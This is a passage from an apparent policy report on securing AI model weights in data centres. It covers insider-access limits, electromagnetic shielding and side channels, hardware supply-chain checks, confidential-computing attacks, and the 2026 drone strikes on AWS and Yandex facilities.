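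Escorting construction workers is much less practical. One escort for every ten workers would mean 300 escorts for a workforce of 3,000, and the operator would have to vet the escorts too. If an inner fence separates the builders from the working halls, only the few who have to cross it, for example to connect a new power line, need an escort.

The strictest root-key rules would suit a small locked room that holds checkpoints, encryption keys and the management network's controls. Few people need to enter it, so the operator could require a witness and advance approval for every visit. But the chips in the main hall also hold the weights in memory while they run the model, so the hall still needs escorts, cameras and hardware protection.

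Advance approval is probably the easiest rule to copy. The operator could link the door system to its repair schedule, so that a valid badge used without a matching job sets off an alarm. Urgent faults would need a quick approval procedure, and insiders would be tempted to misuse it.

### How many people need access to the weights?

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work directly with them on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through a system that limits how much data comes out.

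To see why the number of authorised people matters, suppose each independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is corrupt | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In this example, a two-person rule helps a great deal with 20 people but very little with 1,000. The real risk could be higher, because a corrupt employee may recruit a friend and a state may focus on a small group once it knows who is in it. Each member of a small group also has more power, and the company may struggle if several leave.

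The argument against deep cuts in access is that researchers have to experiment on models to improve them. RAND suggests letting people use the weights without being able to copy them freely. In one of its examples, up to 50 accounts may each take out one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model, but 50 working together would need 20 months. A compressed copy would take less time, so RAND recommends a wide safety margin.

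Such limits make it less important to keep the number of people with access for ordinary research in the low tens, but there is still a strong case for letting only a very small group make complete copies. None of these caps cover the technicians and cleaners who can reach the machines, so a company could cut its list of authorised researchers to 20 and still let hundreds of people into the hall.

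Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar disagreement about strict security measures in general. Experts who wanted the measures and those who stressed their drawbacks mostly agreed that the threat was real and the drawbacks were serious. They differed on whether the protection was worth the lost productivity at a particular company. The answer depends largely on how dangerous or valuable the company's models are.

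### Vetting by nationality and family ties

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would, at their strictest level, limit the most sensitive research to people cleared by a single country and not routinely share it with foreign staff. The security argument for this is strongest when an employee has relatives within reach of a government that uses threats, because even a completely loyal employee may give in. RAND notes that Russia has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

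Nationality is a poor guide to who will become a spy. Two of RAND's examples, Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, were US citizens who worked for American intelligence or law enforcement, so a rule admitting only citizens would not have excluded them. Montes spied for Cuba for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America, and Hanssen said he spied for money.

Such rules can also harm many innocent people. If the check in the vetting example above gave heavy weight to foreign relatives, most of the 80 people wrongly flagged might be immigrants. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. It had dropped its case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a month earlier.

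US law generally forbids private employers to reject workers because of their national origin. It also protects refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship, except where a law or government contract requires citizenship. Export rules may require a licence before some foreign employees can see controlled technology, but companies can apply those rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department said the company's export checks had placed unnecessary burdens on non-citizens.

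A fairer approach is to ask everyone the same questions about debts, threats and outside pressure, judge each answer individually, and allow appeals. An employee whose family is at risk could move to work that doesn't involve the model weights, without losing pay or rank. Operators should rely more on measures that apply to everyone, such as the two-person rule and exit searches, because these don't require anyone to guess who might be disloyal.

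## Shielded rooms, signal leakage and tampering with hardware

Computers give off unintended radio, electrical, acoustic or optical signals, called emanations, and someone with a suitable receiver can sometimes recover information from them. Searching staff for drives as they leave doesn't prevent this kind of leak. TEMPEST is the US name for standards that protect against it. Governments have long kept their most sensitive computers in shielded rooms to block these signals, and some AI security specialists now want the same for machines that hold model weights.

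### How information leaves a room by itself

The currents inside a computer change with the data it is processing, and changing currents produce radio waves. In 1985 Wim van Eck showed that someone in a van outside a building could pick up the signals from a computer monitor and reconstruct the picture. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also lists leaks through sound and light. In 2013 researchers worked out encryption keys from the faint high-pitched noise a computer made while using them. In 2020 others recovered a conversation by pointing a telescope at a light bulb in the room and measuring how the sound made its brightness flicker. A computer's power use also varies with its work, and the variation travels along the mains cable.

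Besides these accidental leaks, malicious software can make a computer transmit data on purpose by varying how hard its memory or processor works. This is mainly useful to an attacker if the computer has no outside network connection. The speeds below come from experiments that MIRI cites, and the times follow from them by division.

| Deliberate signal | Speed (bits per second) | Time to send a 256-bit encryption key | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
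|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips, at very short range | 300,000 | Under 0.001 seconds | 10 months |
| The same, through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | 0.003 seconds | 2.5 years |
| Power line, using software alone | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| Magnetic field, through a shielded cage | 40 | 6 seconds | 6,300 years |

A model's weights are so large that even the fastest of these signals would take most of a year to transmit them. An encryption key or a page of notes on a new algorithm would get out almost at once. A slightly leaky room could therefore keep the weights in but still let out the key to an encrypted copy that somebody had already stolen.

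The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets the maximum speed of any such signal:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the speed in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. In a band of 1 million hertz, a signal with 1 percent of the strength of the noise can carry at most about 14,000 bits per second. If a metal wall makes the signal 100 times weaker, the limit falls to about 140 bits per second. A jammer that makes the noise 100 times stronger has the same effect.

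### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, leak signals, as other computers do. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) showed that a GPU's magnetic signals can reveal the structure of the neural network it is running. *BarraCUDA* (2023) went further and recovered a network's weights from a small GPU of the kind used outside data centres.

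Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant result so far in *Kraken*. They first placed a probe right beside a small Nvidia chip and extracted parameters from its Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in large models. They then ran a language model with about a billion weights on a more powerful gaming card and placed an antenna a metre away, behind a pane of glass. The signal still depended measurably on the weights, and they could also tell from a recording how many tokens the model had generated.

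The attack fell far short of stealing a model. At one metre, Horvath and colleagues needed 2 million recordings to narrow down a single weight, and they assumed they already knew seven others in the same calculation. They say the leak is not yet practical to exploit at that distance and that metal shielding would stop it. An attack in a data hall would probably be harder still, because thousands of chips run side by side and their signals overlap. However, an attacker doesn't always need every weight. If a company has adapted a freely available model by changing a small part of it, only that part is secret.

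Accidental emanations from chips look like a minor risk on a large campus with a wide yard, because anyone holding an antenna a metre from a working chip is already inside the data hall, where there are easier ways to steal. They matter more in a shared building, where a stranger may rent the space on the other side of a wall, and in a hall where an insider could leave a receiver behind. Deliberate transmission is the stronger reason for shielding, since malicious software could use the memory chips as a radio in a room that the operator has cut off from every network. FAI found that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations except at classified sites.

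### The SL5 Standard's rules for a room

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed public rules for shielding an AI data centre. The standard is a voluntary first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from AI companies. It is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

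Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms built to US intelligence standards for handling secrets. Its rules have been adapted for AI, with model weights taking the place of classified documents.

| Feature | Rule | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Every system with network access to protected information is in a Red Zone; a Black Zone has no network path to it | Separates sensitive machines from ordinary ones |
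| Shell | Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous, soundproofed barrier | Stops entry through gaps, and eavesdropping |
| Windows | None, unless a safety code requires one, which must be shielded and unable to open | Stops optical and radio leaks |
| Radio | Shielding around the Red Zone, plus shielded racks for systems that process the weights | Stops emanations and hidden transmitters |
| Power | Dedicated equipment that filters the supply | Stops signals leaving along power lines |
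| Devices | No wireless equipment | Removes ready-made transmitters |
| Cables | Hardened, alarmed conduits for traffic that leaves the Red Zone from machines with access to the weights | Stops tapping |
| Alarms | Response within 5 minutes for open storage or 15 minutes for closed storage | Limits an intruder's time inside |

The cable rule is stricter than the one for SCIFs, which requires protected conduits only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues want them for encrypted traffic too, so that an attacker who has found a flaw in the encryption or stolen a key would still have to get through the conduit without setting off its alarm.

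In a SCIF, closed storage means that staff lock secret material in approved containers when they leave, while open storage means that it stays accessible in the room. A cluster runs all night with the weights in memory, which resembles open storage, so the five-minute response limit would presumably apply. The responders in the earlier worked example also took five minutes, so an operator that meets the limit still needs barriers that delay an intruder for longer than that.

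#### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need to meet the full National Security Agency (NSA) shielding specification or a reduced version, or which TEMPEST zone class a Red Zone belongs in. The answers will affect the cost a good deal. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, TEMPEST certification is extremely expensive for private companies, and a cheaper scheme called ZONE gives somewhat less protection.

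They also leave open whether to isolate the machines that hold weights by rack, by room or by building. Isolating a whole building needs the fewest shielded doors and pipes per chip, but an insider in the building could place a receiver near any machine. Shielding each rack protects against that insider, but technicians must open and reseal a radio-tight door for every repair. Isolation by room falls between the two and seems the most practical choice if the operator already limits who may enter.

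It is also an open question whether Red Zones should share power, cooling and fire suppression, since each shared pipe or cable is a possible route for a signal. The draft would let a company's own security chief certify its rooms, whereas the government accredits real SCIFs. It leaves open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An outside inspector would be better, for the same reason that critics object to nuclear plants judging their own exercises.

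### From the factory to the shredder

A shielded room gives little protection if a server arrives with a hidden device inside. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how NSA staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, added surveillance devices and sent it on to the customers. Other intelligence services could do the same to AI servers, so the operator has to keep track of the hardware throughout its life.

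#### Sourcing and transport

An attacker who can change a chip's design or manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every later protection. An AI company can do little about this alone, because so few factories make advanced chips. Still, it can keep a list of approved suppliers, pass its security terms down to their subcontractors and use more than one source for simpler parts. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage buying their components from China.

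Numbered seals on crates and lorries can show whether somebody opened the shipment on the way, provided the person at the loading dock checks the number and knows what a damaged seal looks like. However, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Roger Johnston studied more than 200 kinds of seal and found that it could defeat them all quickly with simple methods. Buyers can get some protection without seals by using a supplier who doesn't know which servers will end up in the sensitive hall.

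#### Inspection and installation

Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. They also propose that operators test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the security features work, for example by checking that a chip rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature.

Sampling finds widespread tampering much more easily than a targeted attack. If a fraction p of the servers has been altered and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

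1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming that an inspection never misses. If 1 percent of servers contain a hidden device, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding one. If an attacker has altered only 10 servers out of 10,000, checking 300 gives a chance of about 26 percent. The operator should therefore inspect every machine that will hold encryption keys or run the management network, and save sampling for the ordinary servers in the main hall.

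After installation, operators should verify each machine's identity and confirm that it started with approved firmware before it joins the cluster. These checks detect altered software more reliably than altered hardware.

#### Repair

Replacement parts need the same checks as the original hardware to confirm that they are genuine. A site with strict rules has to keep a stock of inspected parts, or technicians will be under pressure to skip the inspection when a server fails. Suppliers like to take failed parts back for analysis, but a part that has stored data or keys should stay on the site, even if the operator loses the warranty payment. The people doing the repairs need to be vetted and to work with a second person present.

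#### Disposal

Thiergart and colleagues say almost nothing about disposing of hardware, although they expect sites to also follow existing high-security rules. Ordinary mistakes in disposal can expose data. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm $35 million, partly because it had hired a moving company to dispose of thousands of drives and servers, and the company had no experience of destroying data. Some of the devices ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them.

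An operator that encrypts every drive can make the contents unreadable by destroying the key, which takes moments and works even on a drive too broken to erase. This fails if someone has already copied the key, so a site that expects state attackers should also destroy the drive. For solid-state drives, the NSA requires machines that reduce them to particles of 2 millimetres or less, because a single surviving memory chip can hold a lot of data. Staff should check each drive's serial number against the inventory before shredding it, so that the operator notices a missing drive the same day and can look for it while the camera footage still exists.

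### What confidential computing promises

Encrypting the drives doesn't protect weights while a chip is using them. Confidential computing is a set of chip features that keep data encrypted and isolated during processing. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the server can't read, even when run by an administrator. The processor encrypts anything it writes from this area to the separate memory chips.

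The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed record of its hardware and the software it is running. An AI company that rents servers can withhold its weights until it receives a valid attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list memory isolation and attestation as the main guarantees a service provider must offer for confidential use of AI models.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists to rank possible projects by importance. Confidential computing for AI came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness.

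#### The interposer attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on these features, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three used an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and its processor. The first two worked on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the method to the newer DDR5 with equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

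TEE.fail demonstrates an attack that recovers secret keys from Intel and AMD servers, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that counted as trustworthy. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one, and a company that relied on the attestation would then send its weights to an attacker's machine. The paper also shows that the stolen keys undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted environment in the server's main processor, so a weakness there also weakens those protections.

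*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory can tell when a value repeats. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) also links the change to the move from PCs to servers. Servers have far more memory to protect, and the older method would have slowed them down.

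#### Replies and fixes

The chip companies did not dispute the findings. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel accepts that the method works on three generations of its DDR5 server processors and repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

AMD has introduced mitigations for some aspects of attacks on memory, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). But *TEE Anchor* concludes that a full fix needs a new encryption engine inside the processor, which a software update can't provide. Servers already in use will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes a software attack, requiring no physical access, that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

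The companies can reasonably point out that they designed these features to stop malicious software, and that someone still has to get to the server to install the interposer, which is difficult in a well-guarded data centre. But many customers want confidential computing because they don't want to trust the owner of the building, who controls the guards and can send a technician to any rack. Their only protection against the owner is a contract and whatever inspections it allows.

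*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) suggests combining attestation with physical evidence. A customer or auditor would receive both proof of what the chips were running and records from tamper-evident cameras and door logs. If someone had opened a rack, the customer could stop trusting attestations from that rack until an inspector had checked it. This would make secret tampering harder, although the auditor would still have to trust the cameras.

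### Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it. In one version MIRI describes, the maker sets the electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. The particles form a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so an inspector can check it against an earlier photograph. Tampering goes unnoticed until someone inspects the enclosure, and by then the attacker may have had the weights for months.

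A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect an opened cover or a drilled wall, and the device immediately erases its encryption keys. Banks use hardware like this to protect the keys for card payments. For traffic between facilities, the SL5 draft requires encryption devices certified to Level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3. It also calls for tamper protection around the AI chips and their memory, where weights are unencrypted during a calculation, and lets each operator choose the mechanism.

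Protecting an AI chip this way is much harder than protecting a bank's key module, which uses little power and can sit in a sealed box for years. A current AI rack gives off more than 100 kilowatts of heat, needs thick power cables and coolant pipes, and breaks down often enough that technicians must open it.

False alarms are another problem. If a site had 1,000 enclosures and each erased its keys by mistake once in 10 years, there would be about two such events a week. During a training run, each one could stop the whole cluster until engineers restored a checkpoint. A saboteur could also set off the sensors. Erasing keys suits the small module that stores them, because that module can have a backup elsewhere. For a rack in the main hall, sounding an alarm and cutting that machine off from the network would probably do less damage.

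### RAND's secure inference data centre

A site that gives up some flexibility can avoid many of these problems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a purpose-built facility that would run finished models at SL5. The design covers inference (using a trained model to answer requests) but not training.

The facility is divided into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. One diode could bring requests in and another could take answers out, with no two-way connection for an intruder to exploit. The software is fixed, and the designers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. RAND says operators could build such a site now with proven technology.

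Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe how a team that included a RAND researcher made similar choices. The team started from the losses it wanted to prevent and removed every feature the site could do without. The result was a special-purpose site with no networking, few people inside and tight limits on what anyone may bring in. Its users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young see limited potential in adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre.

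Having few people inside reduces the number of potential insider threats and makes a two-person rule easier to enforce. Keeping the software fixed means fewer updates that could carry malicious code. But broken machines would have to wait for a scheduled visit, so the site would need spare capacity.

A one-way link out of the building can still carry stolen weights. The SL5 draft therefore calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The table shows the trade-off for a one-terabyte model, assuming 32 bits for each token of text.

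| Outgoing limit | Text the site could send | Time for the whole model to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits per second | About 300 tokens per second | 25 years |
| 1 million bits per second | About 31,000 tokens per second | 3 months |
| 1 billion bits per second | About 31 million tokens per second | Just over 2 hours |

At 300 tokens per second, a small group of analysts could use the model comfortably. A public chatbot with millions of users would need something closer to the last row, which gives almost no protection. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the design's restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. RAND proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claims about security and cost have not yet been tested in a working building.

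### Whether the protection is worth the cost

The materials for moderate shielding may be cheap compared with the racks they protect. MIRI estimates $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price at $4 million each. Filters for the power lines would probably be the largest expense. The estimate comes from a three-week study and assumes mass production, but manufacturers now make most such filters to order. It also excludes the cost of guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices, for example, could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

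Cooling complicates the construction because each opening for air or water is a gap in the metal shell. Builders can cover air vents with a metal honeycomb and run ducts around at least two right angles, which block signals but make it harder to move air. Coolant can carry sound and electrical signals. MIRI suggests breaking this path by letting the water fall through open air into a tank.

Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion, but they weren't built for racks that need as much power and cooling as AI racks do. Maintaining that performance with dozens of pipes and cables passing through the wall would be expensive, which is one reason the choice between the full NSA specification and a reduced one matters.

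Lost productivity could easily cost more than the metal shielding. Under the SL5 draft, engineers can't write and run code interactively on the machines that hold protected weights, because all code there must first pass tests and be signed. A researcher who now tries ten small changes in an afternoon might manage one or two. The draft lets people experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting against the most capable states will also limit remote work, travel and communication.

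Companies that train one model across several campuses would face a harsher restriction. Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network links between the protected areas at different sites, so large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. They speculate that sites could exchange training updates this way once a day. They admit that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule, since many current training methods exchange updates every few seconds. They are asking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough instead.

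For most data centres, full shielding is hard to justify while stolen passwords and bribed employees remain easier routes to the weights. The money would be better spent on hardware checks, secure key storage and limits on outgoing data. Full shielding is easier to justify for a company whose models can do most of its research, the main case the SL5 Task Force has in mind. Such a model would be worth a state's best effort to steal, and the company could do much of its work inside the protected site without serving millions of customers from it.

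### Why shielding is hard to add later

A radio shield has to be continuous, including under the floor. To add one to a finished hall, builders would have to shut down and move the racks, lay metal beneath them, and reroute the pipes and cables through a few filtered openings. During this work, the operator would earn nothing from the chips, and construction workers would be in the hall with them. One badly sealed door or old cable left in the wall can make the shield much less effective.

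The chips are even harder to adapt. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* warns that adding security features to finished chips is expensive, if it is possible at all. New designs take years, so an operator that wants memory isolation controlled by the AI chip, or encryption between chips, has to persuade the manufacturer to include it long before placing an order.

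Upgrades have been slow in government too. ICD 705 dates from 2010, but the Security Industry Association (2026) reports that in January 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence still had to order all SCIFs in the country to meet its requirements by the end of 2028. Most of those rooms contain desks and ordinary computers, which are much easier to move than a training cluster.

MIRI is more optimistic about adding shielding later, but its proposed enclosures are meant to help inspectors check that a country is obeying an AI treaty. The inspectors could tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, a 70-gigabyte model would take more than three years to leak, but an encryption key would take about a twentieth of a second. Added shielding like this could therefore be good enough for a hall full of weights if the operator kept the keys in a smaller, fully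 protected room.

The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It also warns that on the present path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. A company could meet that schedule only if the shell, filtered power and suitable chips were already in place. One compromise is to build a single hall on each new campus to the stricter standard and run it normally until the company needs the protection. The company would pay for the shielding early but could delay the loss of productivity.

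## Drones, missiles and sabotage of power and cooling

Fences, guards and rooms shielded to keep radio signals in won't stop an explosive drone. In 2026 Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Russia attacked commercial data centres in Ukraine, and Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. In countries at peace, saboteurs have mostly attacked the power lines and substations that data centres share with other customers.

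### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next afternoon, "objects" struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and caused sparks and fire, according to an AWS status update quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS later said that drones directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and another exploded near a third site, in Bahrain.

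AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres and designed to fail independently of the other zones. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The third zone kept running, but some of its services faltered because they relied on the other two. Several large UAE banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

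AWS's Bahrain region lost one availability zone. Tom's Hardware dates all three strikes to 1 March, but AWS first reported trouble in Bahrain early on 2 March, according to its updates copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS called it a "localized power issue" for about 18 hours before mentioning a drone.

The explosions caused only part of the damage. Fires broke out, the authorities cut the power, and water from the firefighting soaked equipment. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) describes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. At the worst-hit UAE building, the document lists 14 server racks out of action and five more affected, along with structural damage, water and failed cooling. Nineteen racks is few for a building still out of service months later, so the damage to the building and its cooling probably mattered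 more than the lost racks. The document also describes the hit on the second UAE site as indirect, which doesn't match AWS's public statement.

AWS's estimates of how long recovery would take grew steadily worse.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 2 March, morning | Bahrain will take "many hours" |
| 2 March, afternoon | Bahrain will take at least a day |
| 3 March | Recovery in both regions will be prolonged |
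| 30 April | The UAE region will take several months |
| 15 September | Some data is beyond recovery, and there is no date for restoring either region |

Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that customers cannot recover data they kept only in the availability zone mec1-az2 or only in Bahrain. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. More than six months after the first strikes, over 130 computing services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and AWS had restored five in each place. These counts come from a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

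#### Later strikes

Repairs were slow partly because the attacks continued. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. On 1 April an Iranian attack started a fire at a company's premises in Bahrain. The interior ministry didn't name the company, but the Financial Times identified it as AWS, according to DigiBanglaTech's *AWS Infrastructure Hit* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* that the early April strike left several zones "hard down".

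A further strike in July is much less certain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on 21 July that they had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. According to *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026), nobody had independently verified the claim, and Amazon made no immediate comment. Some later articles, including Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, repeat the claim as fact.

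The Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site in March because AWS hosts US military work there, a claim that bears on whether the strike was lawful. AWS declined to comment on it. In late March the Guards also published a list of 18 companies they might attack.

### Why three zones were not enough

Availability zones protect against accidents. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 0.03 percent. The chance that they fail on the same day is far lower. The failures are no longer independent when an attacker picks targets from a list. Once Iran had decided to attack one Amazon site in the UAE, the others were in much greater danger too.

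The zones were also close together. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, says zones in an AWS region are at most 100 kilometres apart. MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* explains that zones need to be far enough apart that one event is unlikely to affect two, but close enough to exchange data quickly. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel through 100 kilometres of glass fibre, so a bank's database can write each payment in two zones before confirming it, without the customer noticing the delay. If the second copy were 2,000 kilometres away, every confirmation would take at least 20 milliseconds longer, which adds up when one transaction involves dozens of writes.

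Companies usually get around this by keeping a distant copy that runs a few seconds or minutes behind. AWS leaves it to customers to set up that copy, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out. Customers who had a distant copy mostly recovered. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were working again.

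Some customers may have been barred by law from moving their data abroad. Abuwasel, a lawyer who practises in the UAE, argues in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026) that rules requiring sensitive data to stay in the country can leave the backup in the same danger as the original. Moving the data abroad in an emergency might then break those rules. The UAE has since let some organisations move data out while AWS carries out repairs, but this would help little for any customer whose only copy was in the damaged building.

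Cloud companies now offer a way to arrange this beforehand. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, told The National in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that customers were asking about "digital embassies". These let a government move its cloud to another country while keeping control of it. Watters said this was already possible, but that banks, for example, would need their regulators' approval.

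### The strikes on Yandex

Early on 8 October 2026, drones hit the town of Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, where Yandex has a data centre with tens of thousands of servers. Drones hit a second Yandex site, in Kaluga, on 9 October and a third, in Vladimir, on the night of 10–11 October. News reports differ on some dates. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, for instance, puts the first two strikes in the wrong order.

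Yandex trains its AI models, including the language model YandexGPT, on three supercomputers built from Nvidia A100 chips. None of them is at Kaluga, as far as is publicly known.

| Site | What Yandex has confirmed | AI supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | A fire and a complete halt; it could not say whether the equipment was repairable | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Kaluga | Several modules completely disabled, nobody hurt | None reported |
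| Vladimir | A complete halt and damage to infrastructure | Galushkin |

T-Invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, claims that the strikes disabled all three supercomputers. Yandex has declined to say whether the attacks affected the machines, according to Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*. The claim could mean that the machines were temporarily out of use or that they are damaged beyond repair. All three were very probably out of use for at least a while, because a supercomputer can't run in a building that has shut down completely. Nobody outside Yandex has shown that they are damaged beyond repair.

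UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) also summarises T-Invariant's explanation for the damage. Yandex cools the servers by blowing outside air through the halls, which saves a lot of electricity in a cold climate. According to T-Invariant, the air carried soot from the fires into the racks and caused widespread short circuits, and cleaning the servers could take up to half a year. Yandex hasn't confirmed any of this. The mechanism is plausible, because soot can conduct electricity and smoke corrodes circuit boards, but the extent of the damage is unknown.

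The machines are old by international standards, but sanctions make them much harder to replace than their age suggests. Chervonenkis was the world's 19th most powerful supercomputer in 2021 and now ranks 101st, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Kaluga, which Yandex designed as its most powerful site, has a planned capacity of 63 megawatts, The Insider reports in *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. That is about 3 percent of what Meta plans for Hyperion.

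#### Was the data centre the target?

The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* says it was unclear whether the drones were meant for the factory, the data centre or both.

The two later strikes make an accident less likely. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, didn't explicitly claim the attacks, but said Ukraine was responding to Russian strikes on its own data centres in "mirror-like fashion", according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Fire Point, a Ukrainian arms maker, said its drones had been used against Yandex's largest data centre, according to IBC World News's *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*.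 Ukraine therefore probably aimed at the Kaluga site. At Sasovo, the main target could still have been the factory, and Yandex's site may have been hit because it was nearby.

#### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September, including the hosting firms MiroHost and CityHost. One attack briefly cut off 100,000 households from the internet. Russia's defence ministry said the data centres were processing intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground.

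#### How Yandex's customers fared

The Sasovo strike made one of Yandex Cloud's availability zones completely unavailable. The websites of Russian Railways and several news organisations had trouble, and Yandex advised customers to use its other zones. A source told the Russian outlet The Bell that Yandex could lose one data centre without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. Three of Yandex's five large sites were damaged within four days.

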